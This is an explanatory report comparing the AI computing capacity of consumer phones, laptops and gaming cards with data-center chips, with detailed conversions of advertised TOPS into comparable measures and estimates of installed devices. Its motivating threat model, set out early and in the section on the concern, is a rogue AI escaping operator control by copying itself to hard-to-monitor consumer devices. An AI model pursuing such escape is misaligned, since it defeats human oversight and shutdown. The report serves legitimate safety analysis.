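# The growth of AI-capable consumer hardware compared with data-center computing

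## What AI-capable consumer hardware is and why its growth matters

AI-capable consumer hardware means phones, laptops, desktops and gaming graphics cards that can run artificial intelligence models without a remote server. Most heavy AI work happens in data centers full of specialized chips such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. But people own billions of phones and computers, and a growing number of these can do some of the same work, more slowly. Together they form a pool of computing power that no single company owns or monitors.

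The total computing power of consumer devices interests people who study AI safety because some of them worry about rogue AI systems, meaning systems that act outside the control of any legitimate operator. If such a system lost access to data centers, consumer devices would be an obvious place for it to run. How worrying this is depends partly on how much computing power those devices have and whether data-center computing power is growing faster.

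### What a chip does when it runs a model

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Each number, called a parameter or weight, sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing nodes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To write one token, the computer passes the text so far through the network, layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

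Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying grids of numbers. Each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, a rule that *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* uses in its worked example. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that an Nvidia H200, a data-center chip, spent 57–75% of its time on matrix operations while reading a prompt and 65–72% while writing the answer.

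The chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply anything, and fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between reading a prompt and writing a response. When a model reads a prompt, the chip processes all the tokens at once and uses each parameter it fetches for many calculations, so arithmetic speed is the limit. When the model writes, it produces tokens one at a time, and the chip has to read all the parameters from memory for each one. With parameters stored in the usual 16 bits (two bytes), the chip does about one operation per byte it reads. The H200 can do around 206 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so with a single user its arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time. Writing speed then depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number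 of bytes per second a chip can read.

Data centers reduce this problem by serving many users together, so that one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. A phone or laptop usually serves one person. A rogue system could also group many tasks on a single device, but only until memory ran out, because each task needs its own cache of intermediate results. For Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, Patel and Singh put that cache at 17.2 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, which is more than the 16 GB that the weights take.

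Training sets a model's parameters. The computer runs the model over a huge body of text, works out how each parameter contributed to the errors, and adjusts it slightly. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training required about 7.2 × 10²³ operations by this rule. One H100 running at its full advertised 8-bit speed would need more than eleven years to train even this small model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers of leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must exchange updates throughout training, so they need very fast links.

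Scattered consumer devices are much better suited to running models than to training them. Some projects are trying to change this. For example, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) examines splitting training into local pieces small enough for consumer machines. But a rogue system that already has its own weights, or someone else's, doesn't need to train from scratch, and the basic concern applies as long as it can run.

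### Four kinds of device, and the chips they compete with

Data-center accelerators are far more powerful than consumer chips. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalog from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 with 80 GB of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and the newer B200 with 180 GB and 8 terabytes per second. Both use high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and expensive. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the H100's release price at $34,000 and the power draw of a typical AI chip at around 1,000 watts. Operators also connect these chips, 72 to a rack in Nvidia's recent systems, so that one model can run across many of them.

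Phones are at the other end of the range. A modern phone has a main processor, a graphics processor and usually a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power circuit for the arithmetic of neural networks. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) rates phone main processors at about 0.5 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) and recent phone graphics processors at about 4. NPUs are designed to be faster, but all three circuits share the same main memory. The NPU's direct path to that memory is slow, and a faster two-step path is hard for programmers to use fully. NPUs also tend to depend on each vendor's own software. Perhaps as a result, phone NPUs are often idle when an ordinary language model runs, as *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) observes. That paper puts them to use with a different kind of model, which drafts a block of tokens at once. Power is also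 a limit, since reading a number from main memory takes hundreds of times the energy of doing arithmetic on it, and a phone has a small battery and no fan.

A laptop NPU works the same way but has more power and better cooling. It also shares the computer's main memory, so a high advertised TOPS figure is a fairly poor guide to how fast the laptop can generate text.

Desktops with unified memory can hold models too big for any gaming card. In most desktops, the graphics card has its own memory, and a model that doesn't fit there runs badly. A unified-memory machine, such as Apple's Mac Studio, has one large pool of memory that the main processor, graphics processor and NPU all use, though it generally reads models more slowly than a top card would. The category isn't sharply defined, because Apple's laptops have unified memory too. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the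 research organization RAND, notes that US export controls restrict many of the stronger data-center chips but none of the MacBook chips it examined.

Gaming graphics cards are the consumer hardware most similar to data-center chips, which descend from the same designs. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reads memory at up to 1.8 terabytes per second, more than half the rate of the company's H100 data-center chip. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives the card's price as about $2,000, compared with $25,000 or more for an H100. At that bandwidth, the card could generate at most about 110 tokens per second when running Llama 3 8B for one user, however fast its arithmetic. It has less memory than data-center chips, at 32 GB, and lacks anything like the links that connect them.

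### How large models fit on small devices

Memory is the obstacle in all four cases, and two techniques have done a lot to lower it.

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks Llama 3 8B from 16 GB to 4 GB, and because the chip then has a quarter as many bytes to read, the model can generate text up to four times as fast. Patel and Singh report that one popular method reduces parameters to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. But a 70-billion-parameter model still takes 35 GB at 4 bits, slightly more than an RTX 5090 can hold. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below the 4-bit formats already in use, so a forecast shouldn't assume that this gain will repeat.

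A mixture-of-experts model has many specialized sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an early example from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token. That cuts the arithmetic and the data read from memory by almost three quarters. All the experts still have to stay in memory, because any of them might be needed next. Such models therefore suit unified-memory desktops, which have plenty of fairly slow memory.

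This growth matters mainly because many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer can't recall such a model, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and it can run where nobody is monitoring it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, though the gap in cybersecurity skills is six to seven months.

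### The concern, and the case against it

If an AI system escapes its operator's control while running in a data center, someone can probably find it and switch it off. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, drawing on earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, says that data-center computing is easy to govern because it is easy to detect, count and withhold, and because few companies supply it. Satellites can even spot large data centers under construction. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers no longer works if the system can copy itself to other machines. Millions of homes are harder to search than a few hundred data centers. A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control, said that an agent on a consumer device leaves traces indistinguishable from those of its usual user.

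On this view, consumer hardware is a reserve of computing power that legitimate actors can't easily shut off. The larger it is relative to data centers, the smaller the share of the world's computing power those actors can count on controlling.

Sources disagree about how capable a system on such hardware could be. The same engineer called local models on machines costing under $5,000 "really not that smart", and another interviewee said that frontier systems need at least eight to sixteen data-center GPUs, and 72 or more for mixture-of-experts designs. The largest models don't fit on home machines, since a trillion parameters at 4 bits take 500 GB, or the memory of sixteen RTX 5090s, for the weights alone. But Epoch AI found, in data up to August 2025, that a single top gaming card could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It warned that developers often tune small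 models to do well on benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

These two findings are compatible, because a model can be well behind the current frontier, and feel that way in use, while matching the frontier of a year ago. The moving lag matters more for the long-run concern than how the models feel today, because it means that the same card runs better models every year. Puri reports that across more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for one fixed benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri's worry is about human criminals using small models for fraud and disinformation, which is a different threat, but the hardware trend is the same.

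The case against the concern is that consumer hardware may not keep pace with data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added to the world each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, but the doubling time is still far shorter than the time people keep their phones. Cheaper and better ways of linking scattered machines might not close the gap either, since *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the big data-center operators can adopt the same methods. Data centers and consumer devices also compete for supplies. The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones and consoles, and an interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* said memory costs had tripled between 2024 and early 2026.

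Suppose, as a made-up example, that data-center capacity grows 2.5-fold per year and consumer capacity grows 1.5-fold. The ratio of consumer to data-center computing is then multiplied by 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 each year, so after three years it is 0.6³, or about 22%, of its starting value. Over the same three years, consumer capacity grows about 3.4-fold. This would reassure someone who thinks the danger lies in the balance of power, but not someone who thinks it lies in whether a rogue system can find enough hardware to survive at all.

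### How to make the estimate

Replacing the made-up numbers with real ones takes six steps, and each involves a choice that can shift the answer a good deal.

1. Choose a measure. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases on advertised 8-bit arithmetic, with one H100 counting as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Since memory so often sets the pace, a count based on bandwidth or capacity could rank the same devices quite differently. Even among data-center chips the choice matters: Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

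2. Count each class of device. The relevant figure is the installed base, meaning devices still in use, which depends on how long people keep them as well as on yearly sales. Standard tallies are little help here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for instance, covers dedicated AI accelerators, which leaves out phones and laptops.

3. Measure data-center growth in the same unit. The 2.5-fold figure describes yearly growth in new capacity. The total stock grows at that rate only once the pace has held for some time.

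4. Project both pools forward, allowing for the memory supply they share. Treating the two growth rates as independent would probably flatter the consumer side.

5. Discount the consumer pool for usability. A phone in a pocket, on battery power and with its owner looking at the screen, is worth much less to a rogue system than its chip suggests. Many devices are too small to hold a useful model, and home internet connections are far too slow to make a thousand of them behave like a rack of 72 linked chips. This discount could easily outweigh every other uncertainty in the estimate.

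6. Interpret the result, both as a share of all AI computing and as an absolute amount. A pool that is tiny next to the world's data centers might still be enough to keep one determined system running.

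## Choosing a measure that fits both phones and data-center chips

Chip makers advertise AI hardware in TOPS, but they calculate it under different assumptions, and the differences can multiply to more than a factor of ten. Comparing the total advertised TOPS of all phones, laptops and gaming cards with the total for data centers would therefore mean very little.

### What goes into a TOPS figure

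The basic calculation is simple. An AI chip contains many small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Qualcomm (2024) counts this as two operations, which gives the formula:

TOPS = 2 × number of circuits × clock cycles per second ÷ 1 trillion

The result is a theoretical maximum that assumes every circuit is busy in every cycle.

The figure also depends on the number format. Multiplying short numbers takes less circuitry than multiplying long ones, so a chip can often do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and twice as many again at 4 bits. But *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), which reverse-engineered the NPU in Apple's chips, measured a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times from 16 bits to 8. Qualcomm describes 8-bit integers as the industry's standard for TOPS, but Nvidia now uses 4-bit numbers to rate its gaming cards.

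Sparsity can also raise a chip's quoted rate. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern, and the maker may count the skipped work as if the chip had done it. This doubles Nvidia's figures. Ordinary models don't have this pattern unless someone prunes them to fit it, so the "dense" rate, which excludes skipped work, is a better guide. Qualcomm (2025) says it quotes dense rates.

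Finally, some figures cover one processor and others cover the whole chip. Intel's *Introducing Panther Lake by the Numbers* (2025) lists up to 180 "platform TOPS" for a family of laptop chips, while Intel (2026) lists 50 for the NPU in the same family. Neither figure is false, but comparing the 180 with a competitor's NPU figure would overrate the Intel laptops more than threefold. Patel and Singh recommend treating vendors' TOPS as rough classes of capability, which seems right.

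### From 3,352 TOPS to 210 teraflops

The RTX 5090 shows how far a conversion can go. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" and doesn't name a number format. Nvidia's technical description of the chip supplies the missing assumptions:

1. The 3,352 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Without sparsity it is 1,676.
2. At 8 bits the dense rate is 838.
3. At 16 bits it is 419.
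4. If the chip keeps its running totals in 32 bits, the rate falls to 209.5.

A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and a 16-bit running total is too coarse to do this accurately. In Bryngelson's example of adding sixteen thousand ones, a simple 16-bit total stops growing near two thousand, because beyond that point the gaps between the numbers it can represent are larger than one. A 32-bit total is more accurate, but it halves the speed on Nvidia's gaming cards.

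The final figure is about 210 teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second), one-sixteenth of the number on the product page. Qualcomm's formula gives the same result. The card has 680 matrix units running at 2.407 billion cycles per second, and at 64 multiply-adds per unit per cycle, each counted as two operations, that comes to 209.5 trillion operations per second. The previous flagship, the RTX 4090, also works out to 64 multiply-adds per unit per cycle, so the newer card is faster at 16 bits only because it has more units.

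Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits, again with sparsity, so the dense rate is about 989. The RTX 5090 therefore equals 0.21 of an H100. Dividing 3,352 by 1,979 would make the gaming card equal to 1.7 H100s, which is eight times too high.

The H100's dense rate at 8 bits is also 1,979, and Epoch AI uses this figure to define its H100-equivalent. On that basis, the RTX 5090 still comes to 0.21 H100-equivalents with 32-bit totals, but 0.42 with 16-bit totals. Even a careful conversion can therefore vary by a factor of two, depending on whether the model tolerates the lower accuracy of 16-bit totals.

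Comparing advertised rates across number formats also distorts growth estimates. The best sparse rate that Nvidia lists for the RTX 4090 is 1,321 TOPS, at 8 bits, so the advertised numbers suggest a 2.5-fold increase in one generation, to the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compares the two cards in the same format and finds an increase of 27%. Memory bandwidth rose by 78% and capacity by a third. A forecast based on advertised TOPS would include the change of format in its estimate of growth.

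### Arithmetic, bandwidth and capacity

Counts based on arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth or memory capacity give very different answers. The table shows each device's share of one H100, which has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second. For the phone, the table uses speeds measured in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* because they are more reliable than advertised ones.

| Device | Dense 16-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
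|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| RTX 5070 gaming card | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Xiaomi 15 phone (16 GB) | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.20 |

Five of these phones have as much memory as an H100, but it takes 56 to match its memory bandwidth and 124 to match its arithmetic speed. A Mac Studio, a unified-memory desktop, with Apple's M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory has 1.6 times the memory of an H100 but 0.16 times the bandwidth.

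Memory capacity is also the least meaningful measure to add up across devices. Ten phones with 16 GB each can't usefully share a 160 GB model over ordinary internet connections. Capacity works better as a test of whether a single device can hold a given model.

### The ceiling on writing speed

For each token it writes, a chip has to read the parameters it uses and the cache for the text so far. It can do the arithmetic while it reads, but it can't finish before the reading does. So, for a single user:

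maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A chip needs enough memory to hold a model, and its memory bandwidth then limits how fast the model can run. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 35 GB, so an H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second, can generate at most 3,350 ÷ 35 ≈ 96 tokens per second. The Mac Studio, at 546 GB per second, can generate at most about 16. An RTX 5090 has enough bandwidth for 51 but not enough memory to hold the model.

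Long texts lower the maximum speed because the cache grows with the text. An H100 running Llama 3 8B at 16 bits could generate up to 209 tokens per second with an almost empty cache, but only 101 with the 17.2 GB cache of a 128,000-token text.

Mixture-of-experts models raise the maximum generation speed because the chip reads only the experts that each token uses. At 4 bits, Mixtral 8×7B occupies about 23 GB of memory, but the chip reads only about 6.5 GB per token. An RTX 5090 could therefore generate up to 278 tokens per second, compared with 77 for a dense model of the same total size.

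The formula has one exception. Some methods draft several tokens with little computation and have the main model check them together, so one pass through the weights can yield more than one token. With these methods, the ceiling applies to the number of passes rather than the number of tokens.

### When arithmetic sets the pace

The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token. An H100's arithmetic circuits could perform those operations roughly 7,000 times per second, or 74 times as often as its memory can supply the model's weights. To use those circuits fully, the chip has to apply each weight it reads to about 74 tokens at once.

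When a chip processes a long prompt or generates text for many users at once, it uses each weight it loads from memory for many tokens. Arithmetic speed then becomes the limit, and adding memory bandwidth doesn't help much.

The roofline model estimates a program's best possible speed on a chip from three numbers: the chip's peak arithmetic rate P, its memory bandwidth B, and the number of operations I that the program does for each byte it reads. The best possible speed is the smaller of P and I × B. Bandwidth is therefore the limit whenever I is below P ÷ B, which is about 295 operations per byte for an H100 and 117 for an RTX 5090. Bryngelson applied the model to Apple's chips and, on an M5, measured 134 for the graphics processor and 424 for the NPU. Generating text for one user with 4-bit weights involves about four operations per byte, far below all of these values.

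In practice, it takes more simultaneous users than in the simple calculation before the bottleneck shifts from memory bandwidth to computing speed. Users share the model's weights, but each has a separate cache. With long texts, reading those caches can keep memory bandwidth the bottleneck however many users there are.

Even so, the gains from serving many users are large. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia B200, first with one query at a time and then with 64. The energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548, while the chip's power draw rose only from 255 watts to 883. These figures imply that the chip handled about 41 times as many queries per second.

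The value of a consumer device depends heavily on how someone uses it. Running Llama 3 8B at 4 bits, an RTX 5090 holding one conversation can generate at most about 450 tokens per second, while an H100 serving as many users as its arithmetic speed allows could in theory generate about 62,000. By that comparison, the RTX 5090 is worth less than 0.01 of an H100. If it also ran many tasks at once, as a rogue system might arrange, it could approach 0.21 of an H100, which is its share by arithmetic speed, as long as the caches fit in its memory. This would be much harder on a phone.

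### What phones and laptops achieve

In theory, a phone's NPU should reach a good part of its peak rate when processing a prompt and almost none when generating text. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* provides a good test of this, covering four phones with Qualcomm chips, five software packages and more than 400 configurations. On the Xiaomi 15, the NPU peaked at 16.15 TOPS for 8-bit numbers and 7.96 teraflops for 16-bit ones.

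A chip's achieved arithmetic rate is twice the model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens processed per second. Running a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Qualcomm's own software, the Xiaomi 15's NPU processed prompts at 1,219 tokens per second. That is about 3.7 teraflops, or 46% of the measured 16-bit peak. It generated text at 21 tokens per second, which is less than 1% of the peak.

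The phone's main processor generated text faster than the NPU, at 54 tokens per second, despite its far weaker arithmetic, because it read from memory at 57–60 GB per second while the NPU got 39.7 through its direct path. The bandwidth formula gives a ceiling of roughly 80 tokens per second for this model, and the main processor reached about two thirds of it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached nearly 80% of that model's ceiling. The NPU's 8-bit TOPS figure would overpredict the smaller model's speed by a factor of about 100.

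Generating text on a phone uses only a small fraction of the chip's advertised computing speed. Apple rates the NPU in the iPhone 16 Pro at 35 TOPS, and the phone's memory bandwidth is 60 GB per second. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 2 GB, all of which the phone must read for each token, so it can't generate more than 30 tokens per second. That needs at most 0.24 TOPS, or 0.7% of the advertised figure. Doubling the NPU's TOPS wouldn't speed up this task, because memory bandwidth sets the limit.

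Laptop chips show a milder shortfall in pure arithmetic. Bryngelson measured peaks of about 12 teraflops for the NPU in an M1-generation chip and 19.6 for the one in an M5, but 4.8 and 9.5 on a single large matrix multiplication. The M1's NPU has only about 2 MB of its own working memory, and when intermediate results exceed that, it has to keep moving them to and from main memory.

The M5's graphics processor reached 30.9 teraflops, well ahead of the NPU, and its bandwidth was about 230 GB per second, compared with 145 for the NPU when reading weights. The graphics processor is therefore equivalent to about 0.03 of an H100 by arithmetic and 0.07 by bandwidth. The NPU uses less energy. On one large multiplication, the M1's NPU drew 4.4 watts and its graphics processor drew 32.5, though the graphics processor was about twice as fast. Counting Macs by their NPUs would therefore understate what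 they can do when plugged in.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether NPUs help. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (2026) found that moving work to a phone's NPU slowed prompt reading but made the matrix multiplications involved in writing run 1.55 to 1.67 times faster, the opposite of the usual pattern. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) found an NPU faster than a graphics processor with similar bandwidth.

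Software probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, the popular open-source program llama.cpp read prompts more than ten times slower than Qualcomm's software on the same NPU, because it left the matrix circuits unused. *T-MAN* (2025) describes a method that writes 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than Qualcomm's software. A phone NPU benchmark therefore partly measures the software, and its result is likely to go out of date before the phone does. Bandwidth is a more stable basis for a forecast because it sets a limit on writing speed that better software can approach but not exceed, except with drafting methods.

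Most of these results also come from favorable conditions. The phones in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* started cool, with the screen off and in airplane mode, and none of them overheated. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) ran repeated queries and found that two flagship phones lost performance as they warmed up. A separate low-power NPU, the Hailo-10H, stayed steady but generated only 6.9 tokens per second. Heat is less of a problem in a larger machine. Bryngelson ran an M1's NPU continuously for three and a half minutes with no slowdown. Short benchmarks probably overstate the performance of a system running on phones around the clock.

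### Why accuracy per watt doesn't measure the pool

The measures so far count every token equally, whatever its quality. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to account for quality with a measure called intelligence per watt, which is the share of questions a model answers acceptably divided by the average power it draws while answering.

The researchers tested more than 20 models on about a million questions. Roughly half were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. Each model used at most 20 billion parameters per token, and the chips tested ranged from Apple's M4 Max to Nvidia's B200. For the ChatGPT prompts, a local model passed if a judging model rated its answer at least as good as the one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model.

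The best local combination of model and chip for 2023 answered 23.2% of the questions. The best for 2025, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on an M4 Max, answered 71.3%. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold, and the researchers attribute a 3.1-fold gain to better models and a 1.7-fold gain to better hardware. They also report that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, assuming something picks the right model from the whole collection for each question.

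The large improvement in models matters for the rogue AI question because it makes existing devices more useful. The 1.7-fold hardware gain is much weaker evidence because it doesn't describe two years of progress. The card used for 2023 is a Quadro RTX 6000, whose data sheet dates from March 2019.

The power figures for the Mac are also hard to believe. The study finds that a B200 achieves 1.4 times the intelligence per watt of an M4 Max on the same models. Accuracy is the same on both chips, so the Mac must have drawn 1.4 times as much power. The published scores imply about 350 watts for the M4 Max and 255 for the B200. But the Mac's power supply is rated at 480 watts for the entire computer, and the study notes that the chip draws substantially less than that. The study's phone comparison lists 240 watts for the same chip, and its GPT-OSS-120B result implies about 170. If the M4 Max actually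 drew less than 255 watts, the B200's advantage per watt disappears.

Intelligence per watt ignores speed, which is a deeper problem for sizing the consumer pool. With the same 4-bit model, an iPhone 16 Pro scored about seven times higher than an M4 Max but took 36.8 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 for the Mac. The phone was about ten times slower and has about one-ninth of the Mac's memory bandwidth, which further supports using bandwidth to compare single-user speed.

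Speed tests can mislead too when the machines run under different conditions. On tasks where a model used tools over several steps, the M4 Max took about 11 times as long as a server with eight H100s. That ratio implies that one Mac is equivalent to 0.7 of an H100, but the server was handling one task at a time, which leaves most of its capacity unused, and the Mac was running compressed versions of the models.

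### Matching the measure to the question

Memory capacity is the right measure of which models a device can run at all, and memory bandwidth is the right measure of how quickly one copy of an AI system could work on one device. Arithmetic speed is a better measure for training, reading long documents, and running many copies at once on hardware with enough memory.

Comparing the whole consumer pool with data centers is harder, because data centers serve many users at once and most consumer devices don't. Dense arithmetic speed with 32-bit running totals is probably the least bad headline figure. It matches the unit Epoch AI uses for data centers, and using it avoids crediting consumer devices with bandwidth that a data center would use much better. A count should also report bandwidth and exclude devices with too little memory for the model in question. For phones, the result will still be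 closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

Most mistakes in such counts leave a visible sign:

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Comparing a sparse rate with a dense one | The same chip has two published rates in one format, one exactly double the other |
| Comparing 4-bit rates with 16-bit ones | A gaming card appears to outrun an H100 |
| Using a whole-chip figure for an NPU | The word "platform" or "total" appears next to the TOPS |
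| Confusing bits with bytes | A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits comes out at 280 GB |
| Counting every expert when calculating writing speed | Measured speed is several times the supposed ceiling |
| Counting only the active experts when checking whether a model fits | The model file is larger than the device's memory |
| Quoting a many-user total as the speed for one user | Tokens per second exceed bandwidth divided by bytes read per token |
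| Quoting reading speed as writing speed | A phone appears to write more than 1,000 tokens per second |

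## Counting neural processors in phones and laptops

The simplest way to estimate the combined computing power of phones is to multiply the number of phones by the advertised speed of their neural processors. Apple rates the one in the iPhone 16 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second (TOPS), so a billion such phones would do 35 billion trillion. One H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so by this measure the billion phones equal about 17.7 million H100s.

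That number is right only if there are a billion phones in this class and each reaches its advertised speed on useful work. A billion is probably too high for 2026, and the phones fall far short of their advertised speed. Estimates for laptops have the same two problems, but laptop sales data are better, so laptops are a clearer example of how to count.

### From yearly sales to devices in use

Market research firms mostly publish shipments, the number of devices that makers send out in a quarter or a year. To get from there to the installed base, the standard method takes each past year's shipments, multiplies them by the share still in use, and adds up the results:

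installed base = sum over all past years of (shipments that year × share still in use)

The share of PCs still in use falls with age, and the list of shares by age is called a survival curve. Suppose the share is 97% one year after the year of sale, 90% after two years, 80% after three, 65% after four and 50% after five. This curve is an assumption, but it fits the remark in Signal65's *The Case for PC Confidence in 2026* (2026) that the 340 million PCs sold in 2021 are now coming up for replacement.

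The table applies the curve to PCs with an NPU of any speed. The shipment figures for 2023 (Gartner, 2024) and 2024 (Gartner, 2025) come from the research firm Gartner. The 2025 figure is Gartner's forecast share of 31% multiplied by the 270 million PCs that Gartner counted that year, according to ICT Business' *PC Shipments Grew 9.3 Percent in 4Q25*. The 2026 figure is a guess, which assumes that total sales fall by 13.9% and that the NPU share rises to 37% on its way to the 50% that Gartner (2026) expects in 2028.

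| Year of sale | PCs with an NPU shipped (millions) | Share in use at end of 2026 | Still in use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21.5 | 80% | 17 |
| 2024 | 38.1 | 90% | 34 |
| 2025 | 84 | 97% | 81 |
| 2026 | 86 | 100% | 86 |
| Total | | | 218 |

The total is a little low because Gartner's series starts in 2023, and most Macs sold in 2021 and 2022 also had NPUs. The research firm Canalys, now part of Omdia, found that 17% of PCs shipped in 2024 had dedicated AI circuits and that Apple made 54% of those, or roughly 23 million Macs. Sales at that rate in 2021 and 2022 would add about 26 million surviving machines.

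The number for 2026 is the weakest. Intel expects about 130 million PCs with AI hardware that year, according to TechRadar's *Your next device will be an AI PC*, and using that figure raises the total to 262 million. The survival curve affects the total much less. Gartner expects consumers to keep PCs 20% longer by the end of 2026, but stretching the curve by 20% adds only two or three million machines, because most PCs with NPUs are too new to have been thrown away.

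Phones have had NPUs for longer than laptops, so the number in use depends heavily on how long people keep them. If sales are steady, the installed base equals yearly sales multiplied by average lifetime. With an assumed lifetime of four years, sales at the 2025 level of 1.27 billion a year would support about 5.1 billion phones in use. At the 953 million a year forecast for 2027, the base would eventually shrink to 3.8 billion. People would have to keep their phones for more than five years on average to hold it at 5.1 billion.

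### Sales are falling

Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million, according to the research firm IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC blames the cost of memory and expects no recovery before 2028. In December it forecast shipments of 1.09 billion phones in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, followed by a 3.1% rebound, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

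Counterpoint Research has almost the same forecast as IDC for 2026 but expects a drop of only 6% in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). That would mean about 70 million more phones than IDC expects that year. IDC had revised its own 2027 forecast by a similar amount, cutting it by 72 million since August, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

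PCs are doing about as badly. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) puts third-quarter shipments at 62.7 million, down 20.1%, while Omdia's *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides* (2026) puts them at 58.1 million, down 21.2%. IDC forecasts shipments of 255 million in 2026 and 227 million in 2027.

The firms agree on the direction of PC shipments but not on their level. IDC's forecast implies that about 296 million PCs shipped in 2025, compared with Gartner's 270 million. Multiplying one firm's total by another's AI share can introduce an error of around 10%, so the table uses only the percentage decline from IDC and applies it to Gartner's total.

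Falling sales may reduce the pool's computing power less than they seem to, because the decline is mostly in cheap phones. IDC's figures, as Gangwar reports them, show phones under $200 dropping from 533 million in 2025 to 285 million in 2026 and 180 million in 2027. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 737 million, 805 million and 773 million phones priced at $200 or more. But IDC also expects the average phone price to rise 28.7% in 2026. At that rate, a $170 phone would cost $219 and move into the upper group with the same chip inside, so the apparent growth in better phones may come entirely from higher prices.

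These figures allow a rough check on the billion phones in the opening sum. Apple's first phones with a 35-TOPS rating came out in late 2023, and IDC's forecast implies about 254 million iPhones in 2026. Three years of sales at that rate come to about 760 million, before subtracting retired phones and the older models that Apple still sells. A billion phones in this class would therefore have to include several hundred million high-end Android phones. That is possible, but the total is more likely to reach a billion in the next few years than in 2026.

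### What counts as an AI PC

Gartner counts any PC with an embedded NPU, including Macs with Apple's own chips. Canalys uses nearly the same rule. IDC divides NPU-equipped PCs into three classes, and the lowest, "hardware-enabled", covers NPUs below 40 TOPS, according to TweakTown's *AI PCs expected to be close to 60% of total PC shipments*. Counterpoint also has three classes but calls only one "AI-capable", while Canalys uses that term for every PC with an NPU.

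Microsoft's Copilot+ label for Windows computers is the strictest of the common standards. It requires an NPU of at least 40 TOPS, 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage, according to ITPro's *Why the world is about to be swamped with AI PCs*.

The choice of definition changes the count by a factor of ten or more. Canalys found that 23% of PCs shipped in the last quarter of 2024 were AI-capable. IDC found that Copilot+ machines made up 1.9% of the PC market in the following quarter, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose*. Macs account for some of the difference, because they can't carry Microsoft's label however capable they are. PCs with slower NPUs account for most of the rest. In July 2025, Futurum Group (2025) found that the vast majority of AI PCs shipping were still below the Copilot+ level.

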